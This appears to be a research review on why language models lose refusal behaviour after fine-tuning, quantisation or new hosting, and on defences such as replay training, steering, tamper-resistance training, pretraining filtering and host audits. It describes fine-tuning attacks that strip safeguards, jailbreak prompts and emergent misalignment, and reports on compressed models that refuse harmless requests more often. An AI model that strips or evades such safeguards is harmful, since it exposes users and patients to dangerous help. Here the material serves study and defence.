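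Training follows the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. As the weights move, the gradient changes too. After a training time t,

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + ½t² H g + smaller terms

where g and H take their values at the starting point. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss and describes how the gradient turns as the weights move. If g is at right angles to M, the first term does not enter M at all. The second term still can, because multiplying g by H generally gives a vector that points somewhere else. A training path can therefore set off at right angles to every sensitive direction and curve towards one of them.

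The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts, all of which concern the starting point:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** Each of the d directions in M has a sensitivity of at least λ, and the sensitivities of all other directions add up to no more than a small number, ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The part of g that lies in M has a length of at most ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The part of Hg that lies in M has a length of at least γ, after weighting each direction by the square root of its sensitivity.

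Under these conditions the weighted distance travelled into M is at least about ½γt². The safety loss is half the square of that distance, or γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. If the gradient had pointed partly into M from the start, the loss would have grown with t² instead. (The paper's own formula has an extra factor of λ, but its proof gives γ²t⁴, since γ already includes the sensitivity.)

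### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, which both start at zero. Safety depends on y alone, with a sensitivity of 100, so the safety loss is 50y². The fine-tuning loss is −x − ½xy.

At the start the gradient is (−1, 0), so training increases x and leaves y unchanged. But the gradient's y-component is −½x, so once x is above zero, training increases y too.

| Training time | x | y | Safety loss |
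|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.0100 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.403 | 0.0401 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.822 | 0.1621 | 1.31 |

When the time t doubles, y grows about fourfold and the safety loss about sixteenfold. The safe answers are about as likely at time 0.1 as they were before training, but by time 0.8 their typical probability falls to roughly a quarter of its original value. In this example γ is 5, so the formula γ²t⁴/8 gives a safety loss of 1.28 at time 0.8, close to the exact figure.

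The result depends on the term ½xy, which couples x and y. Without it, y never changes, so safety never degrades.

The other change is to make the safety loss 50(y − ¼x²)². At the starting point, the sensitivity is still 100 in the y direction, and all three conditions hold with the same numbers. But the region of safe weights now curves, and the training path happens to curve with it, so the safety loss at time 0.8 is only 0.002.

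### How much the theory establishes

The curved example shows a weakness in the proof. Springer and colleagues' lower bound on the safety loss subtracts an error that can grow with t³. In the early period that the law covers, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error could cancel the predicted t⁴ growth. An appendix allows for sensitive directions that turn as the weights move, but it requires the coupling to outweigh the turning and keeps the t³ error. The proof does not fully support Springer and colleagues' claim that the loss of safety is "structurally inevitable" under their conditions.

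The result also assumes smooth functions and training by very small, plain gradient steps. The main text assumes that the model initially matches the ideal answers exactly, though a weaker assumption would be enough. The result depends most on curvature coupling, which the researchers did not measure because it would have taken too much computation.

They did find that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions, and Guo and colleagues measured the same. But Guo and colleagues also found that safety training had made the model roughly a hundred times less sensitive in most layers, which fits poorly with the idea of a safety-trained model balanced on a sharp ridge.

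Another experiment by Guo and colleagues gives the best support for the part about right angles. They picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful training data. After training on these examples, Llama-3.1-8B still gave unsafe answers to 53% of harmful instructions, compared with 76% after training on random examples. Choosing data by its initial gradients therefore helped, but fell far short of preserving safety.

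Evidence on timing is less favourable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights moved towards those of a copy trained on harmful data. The weights moved quickly at first, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed and the score dropped below 1.

The late collapse resembles the curve Springer and colleagues predicted, but they expected movement into the sensitive directions to start slowly and speed up, while Wang and colleagues found it was fastest at the start. This doesn't refute the prediction, because the two groups define their directions differently. Wang and colleagues think the model tolerates a limited amount of drift and fails once it leaves a safe region.

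In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed, compliance rose by 22 points over 200 training steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps. If compliance had grown with t⁴ throughout the run, almost none of the rise would have come that early. The t⁴ law could still hold for the first few steps, because it covers only an opening stretch of unknown length and describes probabilities, not compliance rates. Nobody has yet shown that it explains the loss of safety behaviour that researchers observe.

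### Emergent misalignment

In the experiments so far, harmless training made models less likely to refuse. Cao and colleagues recount a stranger finding by Betley and colleagues, reported in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026, that fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code can make it misbehave in many areas beyond programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Others have since built similar training sets from bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Springer and colleagues trained two small models on 100 examples of each and compared the results with those of harmless and openly harmful data. They then gave the models 520 harmful requests, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harm. These are the average scores after training all the weights:

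| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| School maths | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Training on a hundred pieces of bad medical advice weakened Llama's safety behaviour far more than training on a hundred maths problems, and the test requests were not limited to medicine. For Qwen, the maths problems did nearly as much damage as the bad advice, so most of the effect on Qwen may have little to do with the advice being bad. The experiment lacks the most useful control, a matching set of good medical advice. It also measured only answers to harmful requests, which is one part of what broad misbehaviour could mean.

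The training method also matters. Training with LoRA on bad medical advice raised Llama's score only to 2.46, while risky financial advice raised it to 4.71. Dialogue summaries and maths left the score at 1.10, no higher than before training.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Some attribute emergent misalignment to a shift in the model's "persona", which they identify from its internal states. Springer and colleagues argue that training on bad advice moves the weights further into the sensitive directions. Their measure of that movement separated most risky datasets from harmless ones with full training, but not clearly with LoRA.

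If the old replies contain clinical mistakes, training on them could teach the model those mistakes and also change its behaviour in other ways, so the hospital's software firm should have someone check the replies first.

### What refusal rates measure

Nearly all these findings come from tests in which researchers send a model harmful requests and a program classifies the answers. These classifications can be badly wrong. Paramkusham first reported that Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse 70% of harmful requests after legal training, but the corrected figure was 10%. The program had searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals that the model wrote with a curly one.

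Nikkumbh and colleagues compared a more sophisticated classifier with human readers. The classifier flagged 5% of Tiny Aya's Korean answers to harmful requests as unsafe before further training on harmless data in English, Korean and Chinese, and 18% afterwards, averaged over three runs. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the runs without knowing which model had written them. In that run, the share of answers judged unsafe rose by 14 percentage points according to the classifier and by 6, 10 and 10 points according to the three readers.

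One of the researchers, also reading without knowing the source, had found no clear rise in smaller samples. The classifier also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless requests, which suggests that it was reacting partly to a change in style. The damage was probably real but smaller than the classifier's figure.

Testing in one language can also miss damage in another. Nikkumbh and colleagues detected no change in the rate of flagged English answers, so a firm that tested only in English would have missed the rise in Korean. That rise was just as large when they left Korean out of the training data. A hospital whose patients write in several languages would need to test in each of them.

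Even an accurate rate doesn't measure how often people will come to harm. An answer that isn't a refusal may be useless to a criminal, and few patients ask a hospital website about malware. But people who want harmful help can rephrase a request until it works, while most of these tests try only direct requests. The tests are most useful for comparing a model before and after training, and even then the classifier's errors may not cancel out. They are also little help in predicting whether the assistant will tell a patient the wrong time to stop eating before an operation.

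## Can safety behaviour be made to survive modification?

The company that controls the training has the best chance of protecting a model's safety behaviour. Suppose the hospital's software firm uses the developer's service to fine-tune the model on old replies to patients, without holding the weights. The developer can screen the replies, constrain the training and test the result. A firm with its own copy of the weights could take the same precautions, but nobody can force it to.

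### Screening the training data

Harmless examples can do much of the damage, so a filter that looks for offensive text will miss them. Wang and colleagues, who tracked how fine-tuning moves a model's weights towards those of a harmful copy, also developed a risk score for single training examples, called SQSD. They train one copy of the model on about 3,000 unsafe answers and another to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. The difference between each copy's weights and the original's gives a danger direction and a safety direction. Scoring an example then takes three steps:

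1. Calculate how one training step on that example alone would change the weights.
2. In each part of the network, scale the change to a standard length. Measure how far it points in the danger direction and subtract how far it points in the safety direction.
3. Add up the results for all parts.

Without the scaling in step 2, examples with short answers get misleadingly high scores.

To test the scores, Wang and colleagues used them to rank the examples in Dolly, then trained separate models on five groups of 1,000, from riskiest to safest. After training, Qwen3-8B answered 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3% of harmful requests, respectively. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell from 80% after the riskiest group to 5% after the safest. Scores calculated on Qwen3-8B ranked the data correctly for a model four times as large, which would save a provider a lot of computing. The scores worked less well for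 a different family of models, as Llama still answered 28% of harmful requests after training on the examples that Qwen's scores rated safest.

These comparisons measured only safety, so a provider can't tell from them how much useful learning it would lose by discarding the riskiest examples.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, use a simpler signal, the length of an example's gradient. A long gradient means that the example pulls hard on the weights. Their method treats each batch of training data as follows:

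1. Calculate the model's loss on every example, and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average. About 68% remain.
2. Calculate the gradient length of each remaining example.
3. Train on the examples closest to the median length, up to a fifth of the original batch.

Each of three models was fine-tuned on Dolly, school maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension, one after the other. The table gives averages over the stages of training.

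| Model | Harmful requests answered: ordinary training | Random selection | Gradient selection | Task score: ordinary training | Gradient selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 54.2 | 58.1 |

Selecting examples at random also helped, so part of the benefit probably comes from training on fewer examples. The averages also hide large differences between stages, especially for Llama. Task scores held up, but the method needs 51% more computation.

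The examples with the longest gradients often called for a very short answer from a model that usually wrote long ones. This seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' finding that exam questions mostly left refusals intact. Both can be true, since Cao and colleagues compared whole collections while Bach and colleagues ranked examples within one. But a provider clearly can't screen by answer length alone.

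### Constraining the training

A provider can also train on all the customer's data but limit how much the training changes the model. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) uses methods from continual learning, the study of how to teach a neural network new tasks without losing old ones. The old task here is refusing harmful requests.

- **Dark Experience Replay (DER)** stores a few hundred safety examples with the raw scores, z, that the safe model gave to each possible next token. While the model learns the customer's task, it is penalised for departing from those scores. The training minimises L + λ‖f(x) − z‖², where L is the loss on the customer's data, f(x) is the current model's scores for a stored request x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
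- **A-GEM** also stores safety examples, but uses them to check each training step. If the customer's gradient g conflicts with the safety gradient s (their dot product is negative), A-GEM replaces g with g − (g·s/‖s‖²)s. For example, if g is (1, −2) and s is (0, 1), the new gradient is (1, 0), and the conflicting part has gone.
- **Learning without Forgetting (LwF)** needs no stored examples. It penalises differences between the internal states of the current model and the safe one as both read the customer's data.
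- **Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)** penalises changes to the individual weights that matter most for safety, as measured by the Fisher information matrix.

The researchers safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 maths problems. In some runs they replaced 10% or 30% of the problems with harmful examples, as a malicious customer might. A dash means they reported no result for that combination.

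| Method | Harmful requests answered: clean data | 10% harmful data | 30% harmful data | Maths score, clean data | Harmless requests refused, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 24.8% | 1.3% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 22.0% | 14.4% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | – | 22.6% | – |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 59.9% | 20.4% | 3.0% |
| EWC | 44.8% | – | – | 23.8% | – |

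DER gave the most reliable protection. It needed only 250 stored examples for the maths task and lowered maths performance by about three points. It also worked on Mistral-7B, where it cut the share of harmful requests answered from 84% to 7% when 10% of the data was harmful. Replaying refusals evidently helps, whether or not forgetting explains why they are lost.

The last column shows a less obvious drawback. The DER model refused about one in seven requests that sound dangerous but are innocent. Such refusals can themselves be unsafe, as when a hospital assistant won't tell a patient the safe limit for a painkiller.

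Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects each weight separately, so it may not prevent small changes that are harmful in combination. In tests by Bach and colleagues, it halved the rate for Qwen2.5 but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

These results come from fairly small models whose only safety training was the researchers' own. A commercial developer's training covers much more, and a few hundred stored examples may not represent it. Alssum and colleagues mention earlier work in which attackers encoded harmful data so that moderation filters did not recognise it, but they did not test this kind of attack.

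A provider therefore still has to test the finished model, with harmless requests as well as harmful ones. It has to test every customised version, because two training runs on the same data can turn out very differently. If a version fails, the provider can refuse to host it.

### Correcting the model while it runs

A deployer may receive a specialised model whose safety behaviour has already been damaged, and lack the money or data to retrain it. Some methods then use a second, better-behaved model to influence the first one's choice of words, but this can badly disrupt its output. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026), the maths model Mathstral's accuracy on school maths fell from 79% to 28% when it was guided by the general model Qwen3-8B. Most of the outputs marked wrong contained the correct answer, but the guide had kept Mathstral writing past the point where it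 would have stopped, and the scoring program picked up a later number.

Their own method, CREST, uses representation steering, which changes a model's internal states as it writes and leaves its weights alone. A one-time setup uses 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts. It finds the layer of the guide model where the two kinds of prompt differ most, and fits a matrix W that translates the guide's internal states into those of the specialised model. It also sets a threshold for danger, based on how the specialised model begins its answers. CREST then handles each request in four steps:

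1. The specialised model writes up to 15 tokens, and CREST scores its internal state for danger.
2. If the score is below the threshold, the model carries on undisturbed.
3. Otherwise the guide supplies a direction d, which points from the answer as it has begun towards a safe treatment of the same request. For the next 50 tokens, CREST changes the internal state h to h + αρWd. Here ρ is the typical size of the state, and α grows with the danger score.
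4. CREST switches off, and the specialised model finishes the answer by itself.

The gains from steering were modest. A programming model wrote insecure code in 14% of 351 cases instead of 18%, a difference of about 14 cases that could partly be chance. Mathstral's rate of safe responses rose from 92% to 96%. A medical model already refused 99% of unsafe requests and stayed there, which shows that steering did not reduce its refusals but not that steering could restore them in a medical model that had lost them. Scores on programming, maths and medical tests changed by at most one percentage point, and answers took 1.3 times as long.

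Gan and colleagues did not test CREST against people trying to trick the model. The method needs access to the model's internal states, so the software firm could use it on open weights but not on a model it reaches through a developer's interface. Whoever runs the copy can also leave out the steering.

### Training for tamper resistance

A developer that publishes weights can't recall them, so any protection has to be in the weights before release. This began to look possible in 2024, when *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues) introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated attempts to retrain it.

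TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round it simulates several short fine-tuning attacks and measures how much dangerous ability each one recovers. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attacks would recover less. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · average of L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

L₁ is low when the attacked model is still poor at the dangerous subject, and L₂ is low when the unattacked model keeps its general abilities. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between L₁ and L₂.

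The researchers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B and tested it with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. On multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, the unprotected model scored 70.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. The TAR model scored 28% before the attacks and 35% on average after them. A model protected by RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal states on a chosen subject, scored 31% before the attacks and 65% after them.

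This resistance lowered the TAR model's score on general knowledge from 67% to 55%. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After five attacks, the protected model complied with 64% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

Later evaluations of the idea were unfavourable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison, citing two studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. One of those studies, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), cautions against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences applied after pretraining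 largely failed.

A defence trained against one set of attacks may fail against another, so the number of fine-tuning steps it survived in its inventors' tests is weak evidence of its robustness. Tamirisa and colleagues found their own defence, TAR, less reliable against some forms of fine-tuning that need less computing power.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Safeguards added to a finished model may hide dangerous knowledge without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* tried to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which it first learns language and facts.

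The filter has two stages. A program first looks for terms from a list of biology vocabulary, and about 92% of the pretraining documents pass because they contain fewer than two. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, can then classify the rest. The filtering takes less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document that contained two or more of the listed terms.

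"Deep Ignorance" compared models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on either unfiltered data or data with dangerous topics filtered out. The filtered models knew much less about those topics, with no measured loss of unrelated ability. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as the best defences applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also failed to restore the knowledge, though it soon undid circuit breaking, another defence, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful material.

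O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large amount in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors. They expect the main obstacle to be good training data, because the research collection and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to build. This argument is reasonable, but a group that has built such a collection can share it with others.

A newer result suggests that undoing data filtering may take less training than previously thought. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured how much medical text a filtered model needed to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. A filtered model with about a billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens.

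They then added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step to be worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. This raised the requirement to 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, with almost no loss in predicting general text. The advantage over filtering alone grew with the size of the model, from 3 times in the smallest. But 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

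The budgets of 300 million and 100,000 tokens are not directly comparable, because predicting medical prose is easier to relearn than answering specialist questions, and because Glarou and Jaggi chose the most efficient attack settings for each model. On medical questions, their suppressed models stayed worse than the filtered ones to the end of the longest attacks. Even so, the budget measured on one task is weak evidence of the budget needed on another.

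Filtering can also remove single words or phrases instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that a developer could later teach a model the removed material fairly efficiently, while an outsider would find this expensive. Glarou and Jaggi's figures make the claim about outsiders harder to accept for small models. With this kind of filtering, their largest model needed just 230,000 tokens to catch up.

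Data filtering has also been tested in biology models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that further training on the withheld data closed the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one on tests with viral proteins, while fine-tuning on a mixture of data closed only part of it. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that the internal states of Evo2-7B, an open-weight biology model, still held information about how dangerous a virus is, even though its developers had filtered the training data.

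Even a perfect filter would have two limits. First, a model can still use dangerous information that somebody includes with a question or that it finds through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but none of the defences in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. Second, filtering removes knowledge but does not change a model's tendency to help with harmful requests, so a hospital's assistant built on a filtered model could lose its refusals as easily as any other. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as using toxic language or helping with crimes.

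### Accidents, deliberate changes and cooperation

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems and describes research on safety tools for open weights as limited. Existing defences deal with different threats.

| Defence | Accidental loss of safety behaviour | Deliberate change | Does it need the modifier's cooperation? |
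|---|---|---|---|
| Screening data and constraining training | Large reduction in tests | DER held up with 30% harmful data; disguised data untested | Not while the provider holds the weights; yes once the modifier has a copy |
| Steering | Small improvement | Untested | Yes, from whoever runs the model |
| Tamper-resistance training | Little evidence | Raised the cost in its inventors' tests; later tests found it unreliable | No |
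| Filtering pretraining data | Missing knowledge stays missing, but refusals have no protection | Raises the cost, by an amount that depends on the task and the attack | No, but users can supply the missing information |

The hospital's main risk is an accident, and its software firm has every reason to help prevent one. The firm can mix a few hundred refusals into its training data and test the result, even when the model's weights are open. Someone who wants the dangerous behaviour faces only the obstacles already in the weights, and the attacks on them in these experiments took hours or days of computing.

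## How can the system in use differ from the one that was tested?

A model can behave differently in use even if nobody trains it further. A host may compress the weights to save money, or run them on different software. The software firm writes a new system prompt and connects new tools, and patients ask questions that no tester thought of.

### Compressing the weights

Developers usually publish each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantisation rounds the weights to coarser values so that the model needs less memory. At 4 bits, each weight can take only sixteen values, and the model shrinks to about a quarter of its size. The programmer Simon Willison points out that most AI labs leave quantisation to hosts and volunteers.

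Compressed copies of a model usually do almost as well as the original on tests of ability, but some refuse far fewer harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, checked 45 compressed versions of six small models. In ten of them, the quality of ordinary answers held up while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a version of Llama-3.2-1B whose quality score went up. Seven of the ten were made with two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed a model's refusal rate by more than 3 points.

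Compression can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 4-bit copies refused 19.1% of these requests on average, compared with 18.6% for the originals. The rate rose by 22 points in one Qwen model and fell by 15 points in another.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) investigated why the results disagree so much. When Kaya started each answer with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24% of requests, and the original for 18%. Those figures come from an automatic judge; Kaya's own reading of the answers put the gap at 19 points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33. By contrast, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts (requests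 worded to get around refusals) than the original, 35% compared with 45%. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at spotting harm.

Kaya then changed the original weights by the same amount in other ways. Random errors, and real rounding errors shuffled among the weights, shifted behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the effect, and enlarging them increased it roughly in proportion. The change in refusals therefore depends on the specific rounding errors in each copy, and a deployer can't predict it from the number of bits.

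All these models are small, with at most about 8 billion weights, and larger ones may tolerate rounding better. But it takes little effort to check a copy by running the same harmful and harmless requests through it and the original, then comparing the rates. Single answers are a bad guide, because Kaya's judge reached a different verdict on 3% to 10% of requests even for 8-bit copies, whose overall rates did not measurably change.

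### Serving software

A host can leave the weights alone and compress the model's working notes instead. While a model reads a conversation it stores intermediate results in what engineers call the KV cache, which takes up a lot of memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives these refusal rates for 320 harmful requests:

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
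| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |

Quantizing the model to four bits changed its total scores little, but two bits lowered them severely. A customer who sends requests to a host cannot directly see how many bits the host uses.

Bugs can matter as much. Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, built to use tools. An engineer ran it on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and sent it Moonshot's set of 4,000 test requests. The requests produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service.

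vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces most of the gap to one omission. The program left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often just carried on the conversation as plain text. Once Moonshot had corrected the files that it publishes with the weights, the count rose to 1,007.

Many of the remaining errors occurred because the model called a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools supplied with the current request. vLLM had no equivalent. If the hospital's software firm withdrew the tool for cancelling operations halfway through a conversation, the model could still try to call it, and the firm's own software would have to reject the call.

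### Moonshot's checks on its hosts

Moonshot AI built that set of requests because users kept complaining that Kimi K2 worked badly on other companies' servers. According to its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and to its own service. It measures whether the host's copy decides to call a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's does, and what share of the copy's tool calls are in a valid form.

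Moonshot combines precision (the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made) and recall (the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made) into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 100% would mean perfect agreement. Moonshot set the pass mark at 80% because answers vary from run to run, and its own service scored only about 84% when its runs were compared with each other.

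In November 2025, ten of twelve outside hosts of the September version of Kimi K2 passed a test of how closely their tool calling matched that of Moonshot, the model's developer. Groq failed with a score of 70%, although all its tool calls were valid, because it differed too often from Moonshot in when it called a tool. Nebius failed with 51% and made about half as many calls as Moonshot. Among the hosts that passed, the share of valid calls ranged from 72% to 100%.

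Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how the company expanded the checks to six for a later model, Kimi K2.6. The checks cover settings, image reading, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming, and a full run takes about 15 hours on two large servers. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do, and it promises a public leaderboard.

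None of the six checks measures refusals, so a host could pass them all with a copy of the model that helps more readily with crimes. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it is grading its competitors against its own service. It has published half of the tool-call requests, and a host could tune its system to handle them. Still, most of the faults Moonshot found look like honest mistakes, and a public score is a sensible remedy for those.

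OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, handles enough traffic to see the same differences in ordinary use. In *Provider Variance*, Clark (2025) writes that the company doesn't believe any of its hosts has deliberately lowered quality. Clark adds that the gaps between hosts on one benchmark shrank within weeks of a model's launch, but that tool calling varied far more than benchmark scores suggested. OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* says the company now re-scores hosts about every five minutes and uses the scores to route requests that involve tools. This probably improves the average answer, but it also means that a hospital assistant could switch hosts between messages unless the software firm restricts it to one.

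### New prompts, tools and users

The software firm normally writes the system prompt, but it may not be the only author. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that hosts add default system prompts, usually without documenting them. Developers also change their own system prompts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that an altered system prompt reached users of Grok on the social network X three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third. These incidents don't show how often altered prompts cause harm, so Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 with and without claude.ai's safety instructions are better evidence on safety.

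Tools and memory, which the software firm usually adds, make errors more serious and can also cause them. Kimi K2, for example, tended to copy a wrongly formatted tool label from an earlier message, and vLLM then discarded the otherwise correct request. An assistant that remembers past conversations could carry a mistake forward in the same way. A test that sends single requests to a model with no tools or conversation history can't find such faults.

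A model often loses its filters when it moves to a new host. A developer that runs a filter on its own servers doesn't pass it on with the weights, so each host has to supply a replacement or do without. The loss matters more if the filter provided much of the safety seen in testing, as it did for Claude Fable 5 in its high-risk fields.

Sometimes the system is unchanged but receives questions that were not in the test. Kaya's two compressed models show how easily a test can miss a problem. Qwen2.5-3B became more harmful only when its answer had already begun compliantly, and not on the jailbreak prompts, where Llama-3.2-3B changed instead. A firm that ran only one of these tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about one of the models. Testing in only one language carries the same risk, as Nikkumbh and colleagues found with Korean.

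### Model Equality Testing

An outsider who can only send requests and read answers can still check whether a host serves the model it names. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question: do the host's answers come from the same distribution as those of a trusted copy? The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a set of prompts. Send each one several times to the trusted copy and to the host, with the same settings.
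2. Compare answers to the same prompt two at a time, and record the share of positions at which they have the same token. This similarity measure is called a Hamming kernel.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of answers:

   D = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the host's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

4. Shuffle all the answers together, deal them into two new sets and calculate D again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a D at least as large as the real one.

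If both sources serve the same model, it doesn't matter which source each answer came from, so the real D should look like a typical D from the shuffled answers. Statisticians call D an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, and step 4 a permutation test.

Suppose an auditor asks four times when a patient must stop eating, and each word counts as one token.

| Trusted copy | Host |
|---|---|
| Six hours before surgery | At midnight before surgery |
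| Six hours before surgery | At midnight before surgery |
| Six hours before admission | At midnight before admission |
| Six hours before admission | At midnight before admission |

Within each set, any two answers match in three or four of the four positions, and their average similarity is 0.833. Two answers from different sets match in one or two positions, and their average similarity is 0.375. So D = 0.833 + 0.833 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.917.

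There are 70 ways to split eight answers into two sets of four. Only two give a D that large: the real split and the same split with the sets swapped. The p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, so at the usual 5% level the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

If one of the host's answers were "Six hours before surgery" instead of "At midnight before surgery", D would fall to 0.417, and 12 of the 70 divisions would give a D at least that large. The p-value would be 0.17, and the auditor could no longer rule out chance. Real audits need many more answers because, in a sample this small, changing one answer can change the conclusion.

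In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues set the test's cut-off by repeatedly drawing two sets of answers from the trusted copy, and used shuffling as a check. They typically used 25 prompts with ten answers each. With that many answers, the test detected quantised or watermarked models with a median probability of 77%, but the rate varied widely between models. It detected the 8-bit version of Llama-3-70B every time and the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B only 8% of the time, compared with the roughly 5% expected from false alarms alone.

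In the summer of 2024 they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each a particular model at a particular host. Nine companies were serving four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed if its answers differed from those produced by Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision, and 11 of the 31 failed. These were all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Some answers differed from those of Meta's weights as much as a different model's would have.

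The failures don't show that any host was cheating. Compression, a different prompt format or a wrongly implemented setting could each cause a failure. Percy Liang also co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that no host saw the results before publication.

### Later audits

Hosts and models have changed since 2024, and auditors now ask how often an endpoint changes without notice. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months. Each time, they requested one token in reply and the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary from hour to hour, but a lasting shift means that something has changed. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

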